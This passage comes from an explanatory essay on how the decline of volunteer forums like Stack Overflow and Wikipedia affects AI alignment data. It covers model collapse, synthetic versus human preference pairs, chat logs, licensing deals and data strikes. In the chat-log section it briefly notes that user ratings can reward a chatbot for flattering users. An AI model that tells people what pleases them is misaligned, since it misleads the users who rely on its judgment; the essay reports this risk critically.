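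Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues from a simple statistical model that even 1% of real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% of *synthetic* data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Both results can hold if they define "collapse" differently, since a mixture may keep a model from deteriorating without making it as good as one trained entirely on human data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the second standard, counting a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would with the same amount of natural data.

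It also matters whether the human data is new. If a developer starts with 100 human explanations and adds 100 synthetic ones in each generation, only a tenth of the collection is human after nine generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that, in a simple setting, keeping all earlier data prevents errors from growing without limit. It also cites an argument that keeping this data only delays collapse, and that each generation may need new human data.

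Another defense is to check synthetic data before training on it. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated without a filter, but when a filter rejected poor images, they looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real examples.

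However, Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated filtering eventually moves the model to the checker's own view of the truth. The checker accepts an answer y if

|y − c| ≤ r + s

where c is the checker's best guess, r is how far it allows the truth to be from that guess, and s allows for random error. Suppose the truth is 10, c is 12 and r + s is 3, so the checker accepts answers from 9 to 15. A model that believes the answer is 7 gives answers spread evenly from 4 to 10. Only those from 9 to 10 pass, and a new model trained on them believes 9.5. The next three models believe 10.75, about 11.4 and about 11.7, and later ones approach 12. The model's error falls from 3 to 0.5 and then climbs toward 2. Filtering helps at first, but in the end the model is exactly as wrong as its checker.

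A similar loop can form without any training, when a chatbot searches the web and finds pages that chatbots wrote. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this by gradually replacing a model's source documents with the model's own answers. The answers became less varied. When researchers repeated the simulation nine times for a question about the best Twitch streamers, different names survived each time, so the result depended partly on chance. Web search can therefore replace volunteers' knowledge of recent events only if people still write about those events.

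### Synthetic preferences on a fixed budget

Developers have already replaced many human choices in alignment training with those of AI judges. A synthetic preference pair costs so little that comparing equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs is little help in deciding how to spend money. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) instead compared human and synthetic pairs at equal budgets in *Human or Synthetic?*.

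They put the price of a human pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair cost 1.02 cents for general helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, including both writing and judging. The number of pairs for each budget follows from these prices:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 | about 20,600 |
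| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

A model with 8 billion parameters made the synthetic pairs by taking on personas from a large invented collection and writing two responses to each request. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, compared each pair 32 times in varying order, and the response that won the majority of comparisons counted as the better one.

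Banerjee and colleagues used the human and synthetic pairs to train three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They first trained each model to imitate the better responses, then trained it on the pairs. They measured each model's win rate, the share of 2,048 test prompts on which an AI judge preferred its response to a reference response from an existing human-labeled dataset.

Banerjee and colleagues found that synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at every budget where they tested both. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. Spending more brought little and sometimes did harm. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness, for example, fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The researchers suspect that examples from a single small generator eventually stop adding anything new.

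Human data improved models more slowly than synthetic data, but it kept helping as spending rose. The best human source for helpfulness was HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by annotators who followed written guidelines. Models trained on up to $1,000 worth of it stayed close to their starting point. With $13,000 worth, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from synthetic data, but Olmo did not.

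For summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. With $13,000 of human pairs, Llama reached a win rate of 59%, compared with 72% at its best with synthetic pairs. Small amounts of human data lowered Qwen's win rate, from 41% before training to 20% with 230 pairs, and Qwen needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

Splitting $13,000 between the two sources didn't help either, since the mixtures did no better on average than the better source alone. This doesn't contradict the advice to keep human data alongside synthetic data, because that advice concerns many generations of training and this experiment covered only one.

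Training on the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes, which volunteers supplied, made all three models worse. Banerjee and colleagues restricted the dataset to four question-and-answer forums, took one pair per post and required the winner to have more than twice the loser's score, but the data still fell well short of HelpSteer3. They suggest that Reddit scores are a poor measure of helpfulness, and that imitating forum comments makes a model sound less like an assistant.

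Votes can still be useful. Wang and colleagues got gains from Stack Exchange votes, but they had far more pairs than Banerjee and colleagues, who never used more than 12,000 from a human source. Wang's team also used the pairs to teach a model to score answers, not to write like a forum user. The loss of their largest model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which they interpret as the model learning a more general way to represent preferences. A developer who wants to use votes probably needs the whole archive and some purpose-made comparisons.

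The study has several limits:

- All the trained models were small, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters. A better generator could raise the ceiling for synthetic data, and larger models might respond differently to both kinds.
- An AI judge decided who won. It agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other, but they checked only 50 comparisons for each task.
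- The judge's instructions for summaries put great weight on brevity and none on sounding human. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries less than half as long, on average, as those trained on human data, so the instructions may have favored them.
- The human price comes from an older project in which crowd workers tried to provoke harmful responses. It covers only their labor, and experts would cost far more. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 gave the same pattern, but that range is narrow.

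Synthetic data's advantage at low budgets is large enough that most of these objections would not erase it. The $13,000 figure is much less certain because it depends on the price of human labor and on the weakness of the synthetic generator.

### Paid experts

Companies can also pay people to do what volunteers do for free. Experts can write answers in specialized subjects, compare responses according to detailed guidelines and explain their choices. They can also judge responses from the model being trained. Lambert explains that developers prefer comparisons of their own model's responses because each family of models has its own tendencies and mistakes. Forum voters can't supply these comparisons because they judged answers that other people wrote.

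A typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks, and the buyer may have to discard much of the first batches. Buyers need to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used in a final model. The work has been moving from ordinary comparisons toward writing prompts and solving problems that are hard for the best models.

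Payment doesn't easily reproduce the circumstances in which volunteers write. Santy and colleagues argue that the best data is "natural", meaning that people produced it while doing something they cared about. For example, a worried parent asking about a child's fever mentions important details that an annotator inventing the same question might leave out. Paid platforms also tend to split work into small, repetitive tasks to collect data faster, which Santy and colleagues think makes people care less about the work. Paying for data can probably produce better answers than most forums provide, but it probably won't draw on the same range of people and problems.

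### Users' chat logs

Chat logs supply the questions that people used to ask on forums. The questions are current, come from people with real needs, and cover problems that people may not want to post in public. Many logs also contain feedback, because chatbots let users mark a response with a thumbs up or down and sometimes ask which of two responses is better. Lambert notes that some companies train on these choices and others only use them to compare models. The logs cost a company little to collect because it is already paying to run the chatbot.

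But a log doesn't contain a person's answer. If someone asks about an error that appeared last week, the chatbot may guess wrong, and the log will record the problem without the solution. The user might return to explain what worked, but has little reason to. On a forum, a stranger who had solved the problem could post the solution.

The person rating the response is also the person who asked, so someone who describes a quarrel and is told they were right may well click thumbs up. On r/AmItheAsshole, strangers with no stake in the quarrel judge who was right. To avoid rewarding flattery, researchers have considered having one person write a prompt and another judge the responses, but Lambert points out that this is impractical in a long conversation.

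Access is another limit. Anyone with access to a forum can read its posts, but companies usually keep their logs private. The decline of forums may barely affect a developer with hundreds of millions of users, but it will affect a university project or a small company.

### Rewards a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check which answer is better. This works for mathematics and code, and also for simple instructions, such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. Lambert describes an easy way to make pairs of better and worse answers for such instructions. A developer asks a model for the poem twice, with and without the rule, and marks the poem that follows the rule as better.

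Grading a model's programs with tests mainly requires computing time and the work of writing problems and tests. Once written, a test can grade millions of attempts without fatigue or a bias toward long answers. Testing can also supply new facts. When a library changes, a developer can install the new version, have a model write programs for it and keep those that run. This could replace many of the volunteers who used to explain such changes, and it is the strongest reason to expect models to stay good at programming as Stack Overflow declines.

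A test checks only what its writer thought to measure, though. A program can confirm that code runs, but not that a beginner would understand the explanation. No program can verify that advice to a grieving person was kind or that a refusal was reasonable. Yi and colleagues point out that many important kinds of training have no reliable automatic reward, and alignment includes a lot of them. For these, developers have to rely on a person's judgment or on a model that imitates it.

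### Does the decline still matter for alignment?

There is a fairly strong case that falling contributions no longer matter. The archive still exists, and the basic skills of a helpful answer, such as patience and clarity, don't go out of date. Olmo 3's developers used model-written responses for its preference pairs. A few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic pairs helped small models more than the same value of human pairs, and the Reddit votes did harm. Programs can check much of the technical work that Stack Overflow used to help with. Jeff Atwood, one of the site's founders, accepts part of this case in Coding Horror's *You Can't "Vibe Code" Love*, which calls chatbots' ability to match a new question with an existing answer "a huge net positive".

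But Atwood also asks where the next training data will come from. Neha Sharma, the Wharton researcher who studied novel questions on Stack Overflow, makes a similar point about AI systems in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*: "they're thinning the source that created them." The substitutes for volunteers still depend on volunteers' work. A generator was trained partly on forums and Wikipedia, a judge was trained on similar text to recognize a good answer, and the DataComp-LM filter still chooses web pages partly by their resemblance to old Reddit answers. Synthetic image captions also depend on models trained on people's captions.

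The budget study shows this dependence. To make synthetic material for summaries, Banerjee and colleagues showed a model a sample post and asked it for "Reddit-style" posts. They then discarded posts whose lengths didn't fit the pattern in the human dataset. The 1.94 cents covers the computing but not the earlier work of the people who wrote on Reddit.

Models can keep learning from volunteers' past work after the volunteers stop, so depending on that work doesn't prove that models need new volunteers. The more serious worry is that the substitutes for volunteers are as out of date as the data they learned from. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns that when a model rewrites a document without safeguards, the result may reflect what the model already knew instead of what the document says. Similarly, a judge that learned its standards from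 text written before 2023 may mark down advice that follows newer standards. The proof by Yi and colleagues suggests that repeated training would then move other models toward the old standards.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly the relevant knowledge and norms change, and whether sources other than volunteers record the changes. Old data is probably fine for explanations of fever. Documentation and tests supply much of the missing information about new software. There are fewer substitutes for volunteers' judgments on questions such as whether advice is kind.

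A controlled experiment could decide between the two positions. A developer would train two models on the same recent news, documentation, synthetic data and automatic tests. The first would also get volunteer data from after 2022, while the second would get only older volunteer data. The generators, judges and filters for the second model would need the same cutoff, or newer volunteer work would reach it indirectly. People who know the subjects would then grade both models, without knowing which was which, on recent software, current norms and advice, and small languages.

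If the two models did equally well, and kept doing so as the cutoff aged, new contributions would no longer matter much for alignment. If the second model fell further behind each year, and better generators and more paid data didn't close the gap, alignment would still depend on new contributions. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The training runs by Fan and colleagues show that a small version is feasible, but they excluded websites based on the sites' crawling rules rather than volunteer data based on its date.

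## Credit, payment, licenses and collective withdrawal

AI developers may still need new volunteer work, but chatbots have taken away much of the audience that encouraged people to volunteer. Websites and AI companies have mostly responded by making deals with each other. Some volunteers want credit or a say in how companies use their work, and a few have tried to withdraw it.

### Who gets the money

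In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to use Stack Overflow's questions and answers to improve its models. OpenAI promised in its announcement, *API Partnership with Stack Overflow* (2024), that ChatGPT would credit the Stack Overflow community, partly "to foster deeper engagement with content". The announcement didn't mention a price or any payment to contributors, though OpenAI expected the deal to help Stack Overflow keep investing in features for the community.

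The companies may have hoped that credit would bring people back, but not enough returned to reverse the decline in questions. The number might have fallen even faster without the deal.

Stack Overflow still sells its archive. In October 2026, the page for *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a Stack Overflow blog post about its developer survey, showed an advertisement for "Stack Data Licensing", which offers "decades of verified, technical knowledge". A company can keep selling old answers for some time after people stop writing new ones, so this income may give it little immediate reason to win volunteers back. Reddit also licenses its users' posts to AI companies, and in both cases the money goes to the company.

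The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, charges for fast and reliable access rather than for the text, which anyone can copy for free. In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise, its service for large commercial users, had revenue of $8.3 million, more than twice the previous year's, and a profit of $3.9 million. It had 13 commercial customers, some of which were trying the service or paying in kind. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners.

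This money supports the Foundation, not individual editors, and each editor would get little if they shared it. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles, so the year's profit comes to about 6 cents per article. AI companies also create some of the Foundation's costs. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) reports that crawlers accounted for 65% of the Foundation's most expensive traffic in 2025.

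*Mining the commons* criticizes these contracts as uncomfortably close to enclosure, the historical fencing of shared land for private profit. That seems too harsh as long as the articles remain free to everyone, including companies that don't pay. The greater risk is that the Foundation comes to depend on a few large customers. It limits Enterprise to 30% of its total revenue for this reason, but the service brought in only 4% in 2024–25, so its share could grow about sevenfold before reaching the limit.

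### What a license can require

Wikipedia and Stack Exchange publish volunteers' text under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike license (CC BY-SA). Anyone can copy or change the text, even to make money, but they must credit the author, link to the license and point out any changes. If they publish an adapted version, they must release it under the same terms.

The record of who wrote a text is often lost early in training. Suppose the nurse had posted her explanation of shivering on Stack Exchange. A developer's software extracts the text of her answer and often leaves out her username. The model then processes the answer in a batch with many other texts. The batch as a whole slightly changes billions of parameters, and later batches change them again. When a chatbot explains shivering, it calculates each word from those parameters and has no record of which texts shaped them. Influence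 functions can estimate which documents mattered, but only roughly and with a lot of computation. The developer could instead publish a list of every author in the training data, but her name among millions wouldn't tell readers what they had learned from her.

Giving credit is much easier when a chatbot searches the web, because the system copies passages from particular pages into the prompt and can show where they came from.

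The Wikimedia Foundation makes a similar distinction in a legal brief, arguing that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably wasn't. *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Foundation asked a federal judge in New York on October 29 for permission to file the brief in the copyright case that includes The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Fair use is copying that American law allows without permission. A license can set conditions only on uses that need permission, so if training is fair use, developers can train on the text without following its license.

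If a court accepted this argument, ChatGPT would have to credit Wikipedia when it copied from an article it had just looked up, but not when it answered from what it had learned in training. This could send some readers back to Wikipedia, but it would do little for people whose work serves as alignment data, because that data affects a model through training. By early November the judge hadn't decided whether to accept the Foundation's brief.

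Other lawsuits over volunteers' text may not help the volunteers either. Reddit is suing Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but if it won, it wouldn't have to share the proceeds with those users.

### Asking for consent

Creative Commons designed its licenses to help people share their work, and volunteers can't use them to allow search engines and researchers but refuse AI training. Website owners therefore rely on robots.txt, a file they use to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. Noroozian and colleagues consider this method too crude. A crawler's name may not reveal what its operator wants the pages for, some operators give false names, and a block aimed at AI companies can also shut out archives and public research.

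Creative Commons and an internet standards group are working on more precise signals for AI use. These signals only express preferences, so their effect depends on whether developers respect them, as the developers of the Swiss model Apertus did with robots.txt. Website operators usually control robots.txt, so a forum that sells its data can block every crawler except its customers', regardless of what the people who wrote the posts want.

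Nobody knows how many volunteers would refuse if asked. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people who build AI, study it, campaign about it or contribute data to it. One type they describe is the "reluctant data contributor", whose data goes into AI systems without meaningful consent. They argue that people need to understand a use before they can consent to it, and that consent still isn't enough if they can't influence the result. These interviews can show why someone might object, but 12 people are too few to show how common the objection is.

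The Swiss study in which nearly everyone donated their chatbot conversations suggests that refusal depends heavily on who is asking and why. A forum could measure refusal by naming the company that wants the data and letting each user choose whether to allow training. It would also need to check who refuses, because if the most careful writers opted out more often than others, the remaining data would be worse than you would expect from the number of refusals.

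### Paying people or thanking them

Supporters of treating data as labor argue that companies profit from people's contributions and should negotiate with contributors as they would with workers. Contributors could form unions, bargain over pay or privacy, and strike if talks failed. Payment could also bring in people who can't afford to answer questions for free, which might make the data more representative.

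Stack Overflow considered paying its users before ChatGPT existed. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said in an interview that the company's research found people "were not in for the money", and that it would be hard to decide what a JavaScript answer was worth compared with a Python one. Greenhalgh, an academic who used to contribute to Stack Exchange, replies in *digital labor and generative AI* that people who don't want payment haven't agreed to let others profit. He compares them to someone who gives away water after a disaster and finds someone else selling it in the next park. The donor may not want a share of the sales. If many volunteers feel this way, a small payment won't satisfy them, and it may make their work feel more commercial.

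The evidence on crowding out gives some support for leaving the work unpaid. But it doesn't show that payment would reduce the number of answers, because a site might lose some volunteers and attract more paid contributors. It also doesn't show how payment would affect quality. A fixed payment per answer would reward people for writing quickly, which they could now do with a chatbot. A payment that depended on votes or an expert's assessment might avoid some of this, but it would cost more to run.

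Shared work is also difficult to pay for fairly. Hundreds of people may have edited a single Wikipedia article, and as Noroozian and colleagues point out, the commons has no single owner who could receive the money on everyone's behalf. Direct payment is easier on a project such as OpenAssistant, where the organizers have a record of who wrote each message.

Recognition has better experimental support. Wachs and colleagues tested upvotes on questions themselves, and they cite an experiment by Jiang (2025) in which anonymous upvotes on the answers of active Stack Overflow users led them to write 15% more answers. The effect of thank-you awards between Wikipedia editors lasted at least 90 days. Reddit's paid-for Gold awards also made recipients post more, but their new posts were more like the one that had won the award. A forum that used awards heavily could therefore get more text with less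 variety.

Using votes as encouragement also makes them less reliable as training data for AI developers. In an experiment on a social news site, also cited by Wachs and colleagues, one artificial upvote raised a post's final rating by 25%, because later voters followed the earlier ones. If a forum gave newcomers upvotes to keep them interested, a preference model trained on those votes would overestimate how much readers liked their posts. A private thank-you note wouldn't distort the votes.

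All of these gains are far smaller than the decline. Stack Overflow received about 99% fewer questions in September 2026 than in November 2022, so a 15% increase among the people who remain would make little difference to the total. Recognition is more useful in communities that are still active, but it does not address Greenhalgh's objection.

### Strikes, blackouts and deleted answers

In June 2023, Stack Exchange moderators went on strike, about a week after the company told them to stop relying on AI detectors. They stopped cleaning up the sites but left the existing text in place. The strike could make new posts less useful to AI developers, since spam and AI-written answers would stay up longer, but it couldn't affect older copies of the sites.

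Reddit moderators also protested in 2023 by making more than 8,000 forums private. Ajmani and colleagues describe this as a protest against Reddit's dealings with AI companies, although the moderators' most immediate complaint was new fees that threatened the third-party apps they used. Making the forums private blocked crawlers, but it also shut out the readers the volunteers wanted to help. Anyone who had already downloaded the posts could still train on them.

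The OpenAI deal led some Stack Overflow users to try to remove their answers. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reports that one of them, a game designer at Epic Games, replaced highly rated answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the original text within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. They regarded posts as part of a collective work and held that users could delete them only in exceptional cases, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024).

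Greenhalgh closed several accounts on the day of the announcement but couldn't delete questions that had answers, or answers that the asker had accepted. According to *Stack Exchange and digital labor*, the site explained that other people had put time into answering the questions and that deletion would deprive future readers. Greenhalgh acknowledges that these rules may be older than the deal.

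Stack Overflow has good reasons to restrict deletion. Deleting a question can also hide an answer that someone else spent an hour writing, which hurts readers. But the same rules protect the archive that the company sells, so it benefits from requiring volunteers to share their work while it doesn't share the revenue. It could have kept the posts online for readers and let contributors exclude their own from licensed training data.

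### Simulating a data strike

In a data strike, people coordinate to put pressure on a company by refusing to contribute data or withdrawing data they have already contributed. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) tested how well this might work against a movie recommendation system, using a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 movies on the website MovieLens.

For each simulated strike, the researchers chose users at random, deleted all their ratings and retrained the system without them. The strikers kept using the site but received generic recommendations based on each movie's average rating. The researchers tried 16 strike sizes, from 0.01% to 99% of users, and repeated each 250 times.

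To measure accuracy, they set some ratings aside for testing. If a user had given four or five stars to n of the test movies, they looked at the system's top n choices among those movies and counted how many the user had liked, h. The score for the whole site is:

score = (sum of h for all users) / (sum of n for all users)

For example, if a user liked four of the test movies and three of them were in the system's top four, h is 3 and n is 4.

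With everyone's ratings, the system scored 77.4%. When 30% of users went on strike by deleting their ratings, the score fell only to 76.7%. Generic recommendations would have scored about 76.0%, so the strike removed about half of the gain from personalization. In a boycott, the same share of users also left the site, and the score fell to 53.9%. Most of this larger drop comes from counting every movie the departed users liked as a miss.

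Vincent and colleagues consider a 30% strike realistic because surveys have found that 28% to 35% of consumers have boycotted a product or chosen one for political reasons. That seems optimistic, because the surveys covered any such action, and getting 30% of a website's users to join the same campaign is much harder.

Strikes were less effective against a larger dataset from the same website. The table shows how much of the benefit of personalization a 30% strike removed:

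| Whose recommendations | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users, including strikers | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

The bottom row is the better guide to language models. Most of the damage in the larger dataset came from the strikers' own recommendations, which became generic because the system no longer knew their tastes. A chatbot doesn't use volunteers' forum answers to tailor its replies to them, so deleting those answers can only deprive the model of what it would have learned from them, and in a large dataset someone else has often written much the same thing. In the larger system, 77% of users would have had to strike to hurt the other users as much as in the smaller one.

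Groups with unusual tastes could do more damage by striking, but mostly to people like themselves. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the score fell by 0.24% for the remaining horror fans and by 0.03% for everyone else. Speakers of a small language might have similar power over a language model, since few other people could replace their writing, but they would also suffer most if the model got worse. Vincent and colleagues expect this dilemma to discourage some groups from striking.

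### Why withdrawal comes too late

The simulated company deletes the strikers' data and retrains its system, which an AI developer may never do. Deleting an answer from a website doesn't remove it from copies that developers have already downloaded, and deleting those copies doesn't change the parameters of a model already trained on it. European and Californian privacy laws let people request the deletion of their personal data. But *Data Leverage* points out that a strike based on deletion is only as effective as the law's power to make companies regularly retrain or delete their models. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't delete every copy, even if it wants to.

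Refusing to write new material avoids these problems, but it pressures AI developers only slowly. Stack Overflow's decline resembles a huge strike that nobody organized, yet AI models became much better at programming during it. Developers could still use the site's archive, and they could also generate new code examples and test them automatically. Volunteers have more bargaining power where recent human knowledge is hard to replace, such as in languages with few speakers.

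Volunteers could also help a competitor. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) propose that people put pressure on a company by giving their data to an organization they prefer. Nobody has to delete old data or retrain a model, and other readers don't lose anything. But if the preferred organization publishes the data openly, as OpenAssistant and Aya did, the company the volunteers wanted to avoid can train on it too.
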